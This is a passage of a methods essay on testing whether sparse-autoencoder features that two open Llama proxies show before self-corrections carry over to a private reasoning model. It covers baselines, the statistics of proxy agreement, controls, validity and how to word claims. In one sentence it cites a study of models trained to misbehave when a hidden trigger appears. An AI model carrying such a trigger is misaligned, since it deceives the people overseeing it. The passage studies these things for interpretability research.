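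Shuffled labels are a weak baseline, so the comparison should also include one that tests a simple alternative explanation. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was correct 82% of the time, compared with 63% for picking the sentence by word overlap and 29% for chance. The team's equivalent of the word-overlap baseline would be a classifier given only the words in the window before each correction. If it separates the two kinds of position as well as the features do, agreement between the proxies may show only that both detect those words.

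Error bars should come from resampling whole problems, since tokens from one transcript aren't independent. Suvorikova and colleagues found that intervals built by resampling whole documents were accurate in a simple simulation but much too narrow when a few rare documents had a large effect. A handful of transcripts with dozens of corrections each could also make the intervals too narrow here, so the team should check whether the result holds without them.

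Rare features need extra care. In the same study, the least active features, which together made up about 10% of total activity, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between dictionaries. A feature that is active only before corrections may well be in that group. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) likewise found that some groups of features are similar across models while many others are not, so an average over the whole dictionary is a poor guide to a particular candidate feature.

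### Reading the result

Before calling a feature "distilled only", the team has to directly test the difference between its effects in the two proxies. Suppose the effect is 0.30 in the distilled model and 0.15 in the base model, each with a standard error of 0.10. The first is clearly above zero and the second isn't, but if the errors are independent, the difference is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.14, which is not clearly different from zero. A feature counts as absent from a proxy only if the confidence interval for its effect excludes any effect large enough to matter.

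| Result on held-out problems | What it permits the team to say | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both, same sign | Both proxies represent something that precedes the subject's corrections | Steer both proxies and compare with random directions |
| Distilled only | Distillation added the feature or changed when it is active, or the base dictionary missed it | Look for the direction in the base model with a probe and a second dictionary |
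| Base only | Distillation removed or moved the feature, or the base model is reacting to unfamiliar text | Check the fit on the distilled model, then try a reinforcement-learning model with the same parent |
| Both, opposite signs | The match is wrong, or the feature changed its role | Match again by activity on web text, then compare the strongest examples |
| Neither | The candidate was noise, or this layer and dictionary don't capture it | Train a probe, then try other layers |

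A feature found only in the base model matters more if the developer trained the subject model using only reinforcement learning, while one found only in the distilled model matters more if the subject learned from another model's reasoning text. The team doesn't know which training method was used, so it should keep both lists and record which proxy each candidate came from.

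## When the proxies agree for the wrong reason

Suppose an uncertainty feature becomes more active before the subject's corrections in both Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek distillation, and the agreement is well above chance. The second result adds less evidence than an independent one would, because the proxies started from the same weights and were given the same transcripts, and the team may have applied the same dictionary to both. The same problem can easily mislead the team about both proxies.

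### How much a second proxy adds

The numbers in this calculation are invented for illustration. Before testing anything, the team thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the result transfers to the subject. Each proxy shows the effect with probability 0.8 if the result transfers and 0.3 if it doesn't. When one proxy shows the effect, the probability of transfer rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

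Now suppose the second proxy copies the first one's result with probability $c$ and otherwise gives an independent result. If both show the effect, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.8\,[c + 0.8(1-c)]}{0.8\,[c + 0.8(1-c)] + 0.3\,[c + 0.3(1-c)]}$$

| How often the second proxy copies the first | Probability that the result transfers |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.88 |
| Half the time | 0.79 |
| Always | 0.73 |

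A proxy that always copies the other adds no evidence. But in this model the proxies can disagree only when no copying took place, so if one shows the effect and the other doesn't, the probability falls to 0.43 regardless of how often copying occurs. The team should therefore give more weight to a disagreement between close relatives than to an agreement.

The calculation assumes that the proxies share true and false results equally often. They may share false ones more, because a misleading phrase in the transcripts affects both. If such phrases caused every false result, both proxies would show a false effect with probability 0.3 and a real effect with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The probability that an effect is real when both proxies show it would then be $0.64/(0.64 + 0.30) \approx 0.68$, which is lower than when one proxy alone shows it.

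Reducing false results can help more than adding proxies. If controls cut the false rate from 0.3 to 0.1, a single proxy gives a probability of $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$, slightly higher than two independent proxies give without controls.

### What the two proxies share

Nobody seems to have measured this kind of dependence for features, but there is good evidence about models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In the copying model above, 60% corresponds to $c = 0.4$. For two closely related Llama models the figure was 97%, or $c \approx 0.96$. Accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

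Adding more models doesn't necessarily fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Some of these shared errors probably come from a tempting option rather than from shared ancestry. That is just as bad for the team, because its proxies also process the same text.

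Shared weights matter most if the team adds a third proxy trained by reinforcement learning from the same base. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, moving a base model's probe to such checkpoints changed its AUC by at most 0.002, so testing one would be almost the same as testing the base model twice. Because the distilled model is further from the base, its agreement is somewhat stronger evidence.

The proxies can also agree because they share a dictionary. If a Llama Scope feature has a misleading label, it will be misleading in both proxies. The feature may also be a quirk of that dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on the same model often contain different features. This is another reason to repeat the comparison with a second dictionary.

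The strongest link between two proxies may be the text they both read. Ma and Liang listed the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from web text, once using mathematics solutions and once using general questions. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the two lists shared only 11 to 32 features. If changing the text replaces most of the list, two models may produce similar lists partly because they read the same text.

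### Features that respond to words

The token-insertion experiment by Ma and Liang is the best evidence of how often a "reasoning" feature tracks wording rather than reasoning. They studied six open models, including both of the team's proxies. For each model, they compared 1,000 passages of reasoning with 1,000 of web text, all cut to 64 tokens, and selected the 100 features whose peak activation differed most by Cohen's $d$ (the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation).

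For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most and added a few of them to web text in eight ways, such as putting three at the start. They counted a candidate as sensitive to tokens if the most effective of the eight ways raised its activation by a $d$ of at least 0.2. The study covers 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates were sensitive. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to 43% to 96%.

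A $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect. If activations followed bell curves, a passage with added tokens would activate the feature more than an unaltered one only 56% of the time. Counting only large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, the main range drops to 23–66%. These are the results for the team's pair:

| Proxy | Reasoning text | Any token effect | Large token effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | Mathematics | 83% | 37% |
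| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | General questions | 67% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 59% | 25% |

The two models can't be compared directly because the layers and dictionaries differ (Llama Scope for the base model, the dictionary behind ReasonScore for the distilled one). But most candidates in each proxy responded to a few words. Two lists selected this way could agree simply because both models respond to "wait" and "let me".

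Ma and Liang then tried to disprove that the features that had passed detected reasoning. They tested up to 20 features per configuration, and 248 across the main configurations. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was ordinary text containing the pattern, which had to raise the feature's activation to at least half the maximum it reached on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of the passages that activated the feature most, which had to bring its activation below 5% of that maximum. They allowed up to ten rounds to find three of each.

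None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One that seemed to mark planning activated on sentences that used "To…", "first", "then" and "must", and also on directions for hikers crossing a mountain pass. A separate run on 37 features from base Llama-3.1-8B had the same result.

They also offer a mathematical reason why dictionaries might favour words. They write an activation on reasoning text as

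$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait" and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $m$ other directions. Even if the dictionary contains all the right directions, the penalty $\lambda$ on active features reduces the cue's strength only from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. The share of the variable part's energy (its squared length) that survives is, on average,

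$$2\left[(1+u^2)\big(1-\Phi(u)\big) - u\,\phi(u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With $\lambda = 0.2b$, about 15% survives when $m = 100$ and 0.04% when $m = 900$. A cue with $a = b$ keeps 90% of its strength in both cases. So the dictionary keeps the word and loses most of what differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. The model is very simplified, and Ma and Liang present it as a motivation for their experiments rather than a description of how real dictionaries train.

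### What these results refute

The experiments refute the common inference that a feature must represent reasoning if it is more active on reasoning text. They don't show that the models lack internal reasoning, or that dictionaries can't capture any of it. Ma and Liang say the relevant information could be spread over many features, or one feature could respond to both a cue word and a real part of the reasoning. A feature can also be useful for steering regardless of what it represents.

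Their standard is also demanding, because some of the paraphrases turned first-person working into a summary. In one example, the original text contains first-person reasoning that concludes a problem about stickers calls for subtraction, while the paraphrase just states that subtracting one number from the other gives the answer. A feature for deciding what to do next could reasonably be inactive on the paraphrase.

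The failure rate may also be lower for the team. Ma and Liang compared reasoning with web text, which differ in vocabulary, tone and subject. The team compares positions before corrections with similar positions in the same transcripts, which removes many of those differences. It does not remove differences in the hedging words just before a correction, which are the words most likely to cause failures.

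### Text-only baselines

A classifier trained only on the text measures how much can be predicted from the wording alone. Tsatsos trained several to detect harmful requests, using the same prompts and held-out groups as his probes. The best one counted sequences of three to five characters and gave less weight to common ones.

| Test prompts | Best text-only AUC | AUC of the four base-model probes | Probes' advantage |
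|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 | 0.15–0.20 |
| OR-Bench | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 | 0.03–0.20 |

On XSTest the probes clearly detected more than words, and each beat the text classifier on all eight held-out groups. This is a fair test because the safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. On OR-Bench the advantage mostly shrank, and for Llama-3.1-8B the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. Measured by class separation, the Llama probe scores 1.88 on XSTest and the text classifier 0.86, compared with 0.62 and 0.51 on OR-Bench. A probe that barely beats the text classifier on the base model can still transfer well to the distilled one, so agreement between proxies can hide how small the probe's advantage is.

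*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller gap on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests. Probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data, while simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. But the probes did badly on harmful requests from other collections, in some cases catching almost none.

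Clear feature labels don't rule out this problem either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, a language model could explain these features about as well as those of the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each input token a new random vector every time it appeared. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas those in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, so a readable "wait" feature can arise without the model having learned anything.

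### Five controls, in order

The team should apply these controls to every candidate on which the proxies agree.

1. *Token injection.* Insert the feature's top tokens into web text and into calculations that the subject didn't correct, then run both proxies. The team already did a version of this on one proxy when it selected its candidates. If the feature becomes active in both, the words alone can explain the agreement. If it does so in only one, the proxies may agree for different reasons. If it stays inactive in both, single words are an unlikely explanation, but longer patterns are still possible.

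2. *Paraphrase.* Reword the text before each correction while keeping the numbers, any mistakes and any doubt the subject expressed. If the effect remains in both proxies, the original wording wasn't responsible. If it disappears, the wording probably was, although the dictionary may also be at fault.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new text resembling each feature's strongest examples. Of 1,347 features with clear interpretations, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found that the texts that failed to activate a feature were nearly as good a match as real examples. A dictionary that keeps only the $K$ strongest features can also drop one that has barely weakened. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples of features that ranked 128th on a sentence,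 just inside the cutoff, and between 134th and 205th on its paraphrase. The team should use several paraphrases and look at the feature's strength before the cutoff is applied.

3. *Text-only classifier.* Compare the AUC of the word-only classifier from the agreement test with that of the candidate features on held-out problems. If the scores are about equal, the features add little to the words. If the features do much better, they detect something that word counts miss, though it may still be visible on the page. The team should repeat the comparison on transcripts from other kinds of problem, since Tsatsos's margin depended so much on the test set.

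4. *Unrelated model family.* Run a model such as Qwen2.5-14B over the same transcripts and look for the same effect with a probe or its own dictionary. If the effect is missing, it may depend on Llama's ancestry, or the Qwen tools may have failed to find it. If it is present, shared Llama weights aren't needed to explain it, but the text still could be.

5. *Shuffled labels.* Rerun the whole search with the correction labels shuffled, as in the estimate of chance agreement. If the proxies agree just as well, the search procedure created the agreement. If they agree much less, the effect really is linked to corrections. Shuffling breaks the link to words as well as the link to anything internal, so this control can't tell them apart.

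Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline. The team could add one here by replacing Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers of similar size and training a probe on the resulting activations. Llama Scope would not work for this, because its directions were learned from the trained model. If the random model's probe separates the positions almost as well as the trained model's, most of the signal was already in the tokens.

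### When an unrelated family agrees

Agreement from Qwen is ambiguous because Qwen also reads the subject's transcript. It may have a general uncertainty feature that many language models develop, or it may be responding to "hmm" just as the Llama models do. It can even be uncertain whether two models are unrelated. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no relationship between them.

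To tell whether a feature represents uncertainty in general or only detects hedging words, the team needs passages in which the wording and the soundness of the calculation vary independently. It can write sound and doubtful versions of a calculation, each with and without hedging words, and run all three models on the four passages. A general uncertainty feature should respond to the doubtful calculations even without hedging words, while a word detector should respond to hedging words even when the calculation is sound.

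Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on harmful requests, replacing the dangerous content but keeping the phrasing, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same requests, the figure rose to 83–100%, which suggests that the probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased.

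A feature that passes this test may still reflect the problem rather than the model being studied. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of an unrelated model that read the same question. They used instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of similar size. On the full test sets, the unrelated models' activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. The models were right or wrong on the same questions about 75% to 80% of the time, so a probe could succeed by detecting which questions were hard.

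Ashuach and colleagues also tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still had none on mathematics. The mathematics result suggests that, at least before a model starts its answer, much of what predicts its success is a property of the question that any capable model can detect.

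The team can borrow this design by looking for mistakes that the subject left uncorrected. If the candidate feature is as active at those mistakes as it is before corrections, it detects mistakes in the text, not the subject's decision to correct them. The team can also test the feature on corrections where Qwen gives "Wait" a low probability. A Llama feature that still precedes those corrections is harder to explain as a response to something any model would detect. The team should select the feature on all the data and use these cases only for testing, because selecting it where the models disagree would favor features that merely predict the opposite of what Qwen does.

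### What shared ancestry is good for

Shared ancestry is a good reason to choose these proxies when studying features the subject could have inherited. The subject also came from Llama-3.1-8B, so a feature found in both its parent and its sibling is more likely to be in the subject than one found in an unrelated model. Tsatsos cites an Anthropic study of models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In that study, a direction for detecting the trigger carried over well between models with different hidden goals and the same base, but not between models with different bases.

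In the illustrative calculation, ancestry justifies a higher starting probability. If the team started at 0.8 instead of 0.5, one positive proxy would raise the probability to 0.91. A second related proxy would still add less than an independent one, and inheritance isn't guaranteed. Tsatsos also cites Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, who found that how a model computes refusal depends on its post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

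The argument doesn't apply to what private training added, such as a habit of writing "Wait" before calling an in-house tool. Each proxy is equally likely to show an uncertainty feature whether or not the subject learned that habit, so the two probabilities in the calculation are the same. A team that starts at 0.5 stays at 0.5 however many proxies agree.

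## Testing the result on the subject and wording the claim

However carefully the team studies its two proxies, they can't show whether the result extends to the private subject. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, make this point about a related practice, in which developers who can't afford to train a huge model repeatedly run their experiments on small ones. They sort what can go wrong into four types of validity:

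- *Statistical validity*: is the estimate reliable, given the size of the sample?
- *Internal validity*: does it reflect a genuine causal effect?
- *External validity*: does it extend to the training recipe the researcher cares about?
- *Construct validity*: do the measurements capture what the question asks about?

The team's held-out problems help with statistical validity, steering the proxies helps with internal validity, and the tests for word detectors help with construct validity, but none of these helps with external validity.

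König and colleagues use "proxy model" to mean a smaller model trained with a scaled-down version of the target's recipe. Their central argument is that somebody has to test the target, because experiments on proxies can't establish how far their own results extend. That argument also applies to the team's proxies, which have the subject's size and ancestry but a different recipe. The warning about recipes applies more strongly, because predictions break down more often between recipes than between model sizes. Small models often predict the pretraining loss of large ones well, but conclusions about which training data to choose, for example, can change when other training settings do.

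Other parts of the argument don't carry over. The team has no scaling law to extrapolate with. König and colleagues also rate proxy models highly on internal and construct validity, because the researcher controls the training and tests the same change that the target would undergo. The team controlled neither proxy's training, and DeepSeek's distillation is closer to what König and colleagues call a proxy treatment, a more convenient change studied in place of the real one (here, the developer's training). Their example comes from privacy research, where fine-tuning a model several times on the same data to imitate a single pass of pretraining overstates how much private data models leak. Distillation could similarly overstate how many new features the developer's training created.

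### Tests at each level of access

| Access | Test | What a positive result confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Predict which new prompts will produce more corrections | The account predicts the subject's behaviour | Whether the subject has the feature |
| Token probabilities | Delete parts of the context and see how the odds of "Wait" change | The subject and the proxies depend on the same text | Whether they use the same feature to process it |
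| Activations computed by the owner | Apply the team's features and probes to the subject | The direction is active before the subject's corrections | Whether the subject uses it |
| Full weights | Amplify and remove the direction | Changing the direction changes how often the subject corrects itself | Whether it is the usual cause, or the only one |

If the team has access only to the subject's outputs, it can write pairs of problems that match closely in wording and difficulty but activate the feature to different degrees in both proxies. It writes down its predictions, sends the problems to the subject and counts how often the subject corrects itself. If the subject does so equally often on both kinds of problem, that is evidence against the team's account.

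A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because an account can predict the subject without capturing anything specific to it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gave a judge one model's written reasoning and asked it to predict the answers of that model and of others. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's score by 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit wasn't specific to Llama. The team should also use its account to predict Qwen's corrections, and check whether it predicts the subject's corrections any better than Qwen's.

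Token probabilities give a finer measurement than counting corrections. Chlenski and colleagues use the difference between two log-probabilities, which for the team would be

$$\ell = \log P(\text{Wait}) - \log P(t) = z^\top(u_{\text{Wait}} - u_t)$$

Here $t$ is another likely token, $z$ is the model's final normalised activation, and the vectors $u$ turn that activation into a score for each token. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels out, so two numbers from the interface give one coordinate of a hidden activation. The team can delete the line with the arithmetic slip, measure how far $\ell$ falls, and check whether the feature also falls in the proxies after the same deletion. This requires an interface that accepts a partly written answer.

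A hosted model also has to return a value for "Wait", and it won't if the word isn't among the most likely tokens. The hosted models that Chlenski and colleagues tested returned only the top 19. When they filled the gaps with extreme values instead of leaving those cases out, the median agreement between open and hosted models on sentence deletion fell from 0.404 to 0.165. Leaving the cases out is safer, as long as the team reports how many it dropped. Hosted models can also change without notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeat runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier. The team should collect all its conditions within a few days and record the dates.

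If the developer is willing to compute activations, the team can send a script with its frozen list of features and get back one effect size per feature. The script should first measure how well the dictionary fits the subject, because a feature can appear to be missing when the fit is bad. Besides the features on which the proxies agreed, the list should include those on which they disagreed and a random sample of others for comparison.

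Full weights allow a causal test, which the developer can run privately. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, offer a useful way to score one. They moved directions for refusal, correct answers and sentiment between 11 instruction-tuned models, using linear maps between the models' activations. They then compared each transferred direction with the target's own:

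$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the behaviour without steering, and the other two terms are the behaviour with the transferred direction and with a direction computed from the subject's own activations. Suppose the subject corrects itself on 20% of problems without steering, 44% with the transferred direction and 50% with its own. Then $R = 24/30 = 0.8$. Armstrong and colleagues left out models whose own direction didn't work, because the ratio is meaningless when the denominator is close to zero.

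The developer should also remove the direction and see whether the corrections become rarer. Amplifying it shows only that it can produce corrections.

### A rehearsal on an open model

Most teams will never get that far with a private model, but they can estimate how well their procedure works by rehearsing it on an open reasoning model from the same base. The team treats this stand-in as private, collects transcripts from it, runs the whole procedure on the two proxies and freezes the list of features. It also decides what will count as transfer, for example an effect before corrections that has the predicted sign and a confidence interval that excludes zero. Only then does it examine the stand-in's internals and count how many of the listed features transfer.

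*Sightline* (2026), which estimates which inputs reach the output of a language-model call, used this design. It treated each of four open models as closed and used each of the other three as a surrogate to read its recorded calls, giving twelve pairs. The surrogates' readings scored between 4.2 points below and 3.2 points above those made with the closed model's own internals. The design works for checking one surrogate at a time, but *Sightline* didn't study features or test whether two surrogates that agree are more reliable than one.

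If a team's subject learned from another model's text, the Olmo-3 RL-Zero models are a poor stand-in. Reinforcement learning barely changed their weights, so almost anything found in the base model should transfer to them, and a high score there would not be evidence of transfer to the subject. For the Llama pair, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B is a possible stand-in if the team can confirm its exact parent. Otherwise, the team could fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on a different teacher's reasoning.

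Suppose the rehearsal gives these invented results:

| Feature found in | Features tested | Transferred | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both proxies | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| One proxy only | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35–65% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual plus-or-minus formula for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

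with $\hat p = 0.70$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$ for the first row.

The 70% alone doesn't show whether agreement between the proxies matters. If 70% of the features found in only one proxy had also transferred, the second proxy would have added nothing, and the figure would show only that most features survive in this stand-in or that the team set a lenient standard. Agreement contributes the 20-point difference between the rows. A team that ignored agreement and picked from all 80 features would be right 60% of the time.

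The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to +39 points, so the rehearsal doesn't clearly show that agreement helps. With 80 features in each row and the same rates, the interval would be roughly +5 to +35 points. Both intervals assume that the features are independent, which they probably aren't.

The second row can also hide a difference between the two models. Suppose it contained 20 features found only in the base model, of which 15 transferred, and 20 found only in the distilled model, of which 5 transferred. The base-only features would then have transferred at 75%, slightly more often than the agreed ones. For a subject like this stand-in, the team would do better to trust the base model than to look for agreement, so it should report base-only and distilled-only features separately.

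### Why the rate may not carry over

The interval of 55–82% covers variation across features in the same stand-in, but not how the procedure would perform on another subject. Armstrong and colleagues studied 110 pairs drawn from only 11 models, and their intervals were two to three times as wide when they resampled models instead of pairs. A similar widening would make the team's 27-point interval 54 to 81 points wide, which is nearly useless. The team can't calculate the wider interval because it has only one stand-in.

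Their results also show that transfer can depend heavily on the target model and on the details of the procedure. When they fitted the maps on ordinary questions, the transferred refusal directions had on average 54% of the effect of the target's own directions, and the differences between model pairs depended mostly on which model received the direction. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised the average to 102%.

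The best remedy is to rehearse on several stand-ins trained in different ways, tuning the procedure on one and keeping it fixed for the rest. The comparison between agreed and single-proxy features is more likely to hold across stand-ins than the rates themselves, because a stand-in that keeps most of its parent's features raises the rates for both. If agreement made no difference, agreed features would still do better in all of five rehearsals about 3% of the time, so that result would be decent evidence that agreement helps.

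### Does agreement predict transfer?

The main gap in this method is that nobody seems to have measured how often a feature found in both a base model and a distilled model also appears in a third model from the same base. Without that number, a team can report that two proxies agree, but not how strongly their agreement suggests that the subject model has the feature too.

The most encouraging evidence comes from dictionaries shared by several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps the activations of different models into a common space and trains a single dictionary there on four of them. On the same input, any two of these four models had a Jaccard overlap of 0.591 to 0.614 between their 32 strongest features, or about 24 features in common. OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary, overlapped with them just as much (0.602 to 0.613), so the shared features also appeared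 in a model outside the training set. But the adapters are designed to make models comparable, which may create some of the overlap, and the overlap measures only which features are active, not what they do.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary on four base models of about a billion parameters each. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. They then froze the dictionary and attached new models, including some with post-training, and it reconstructed their activations nearly as well as dedicated dictionaries would. But each new model got its own trained encoder and decoder, so the result shows that the old features can describe a new model, not that any particular feature has kept its role.

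Other results suggest that models can be most alike in properties that have little effect on their answers. Chlenski and colleagues found that open models distribute their attention over a prompt very similarly, with a median squared correlation of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in how deleting parts of the prompt changed another model's answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) similarly reports that models share features for whether an answer is correct, but that those features aren't causal and the causal computation differs between architectures. It predicts that findings about early layers will transfer much better than findings about late ones, because the similarity of activations (CKA) drops from 0.875 before a model's answer settles to 0.274 afterwards. The team's two models are more closely related than the models in these studies,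 so the drop may be smaller for them.

A first estimate may already be possible for a simpler kind of claim, about which sentence in a prompt most influences the model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues used both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to predict this sentence for a hosted model. When each surrogate's own answer depended heavily on one sentence, it was the same sentence for both 90% of the time. The next step would be to compare how often the hosted model also relied on the predicted sentence when the surrogates agreed and when they disagreed. This would need little new computing because the code and results are public. It would test agreement about inputs rather than features, and between unrelated models, but it would still be the first direct measurement of what a second surrogate adds.

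### Wording the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that changing one would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence for one kind doesn't support the next. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Often the problem was a single word, as when some papers wrote "encodes" or "the circuit" although their experiments had shown only that replacing certain activations changed the model's behaviour.

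For the team's study, these three sentences run from the weakest claim to the strongest. The figures are invented.

1. "In Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek-R1 distillation, feature F is more active before the subject's self-corrections than at matched positions; we did not test whether the subject has this feature." This needs agreement on held-out problems and the controls for word detection. A rehearsal would permit a further sentence giving both transfer rates and naming the stand-in, but it would not change this one.

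2. "In the subject's own layer-15 activations, the direction of feature F is more active before self-corrections than at matched positions in held-out transcripts." This needs activations from the developer, but no longer depends on the proxies being good substitutes.

3. "Amplifying this direction at layer 15 raised the share of held-out problems on which the subject corrected itself from 20% to 44%, more than any of 19 random directions with the same side effect, and removing it lowered the share to 12%." This needs interventions on the subject itself.

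Even the third sentence doesn't justify writing that "an uncertainty feature drives the subject's self-corrections". The direction may encode something besides uncertainty, and other mechanisms may also produce self-corrections. The team tested only one layer and one set of problems, so the sentence should name the layer and the problem set.

### What to report

- *Ancestry.* Give the exact checkpoints of both proxies, explain how the team knows the subject's parent, and state who wrote the subject's reasoning data, or that nobody outside knows.

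- *Dictionary fit.* Report active features, variance explained and loss increase for each model, on transcripts as well as web text, and separately for the tokens before corrections. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, go further and calculate an upper limit on a model's expected loss from a version that runs on the dictionary's reconstructions. They count the limit as informative if it beats uniform guessing, which is a low bar, and they say that it doesn't address the meaning or causal role of single features.

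- *Layer.* Name the layer and site, and list every other layer the team tried. In Llama-3-8B, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal got much better limits at later layers, while in GPT-2 Small the layer mattered much less. A good fit at one layer is therefore no guarantee for another.

- *Prompt format.* State the template, the treatment of start tokens and the exact positions compared. For a hosted subject, add the model version and the dates.

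- *Disagreements.* Give the number of features in every row of the outcome table, including those found in one proxy only and those with opposite signs. A reader who sees only the 40 agreed features can't tell whether the team started with 60 candidates or 6,000.

- *Null results.* List the features that failed a control, the directions that did nothing when steered and the strengths tried. If a rehearsal went badly, report it beside the main result, because it may be the best available estimate of how often the procedure is wrong.
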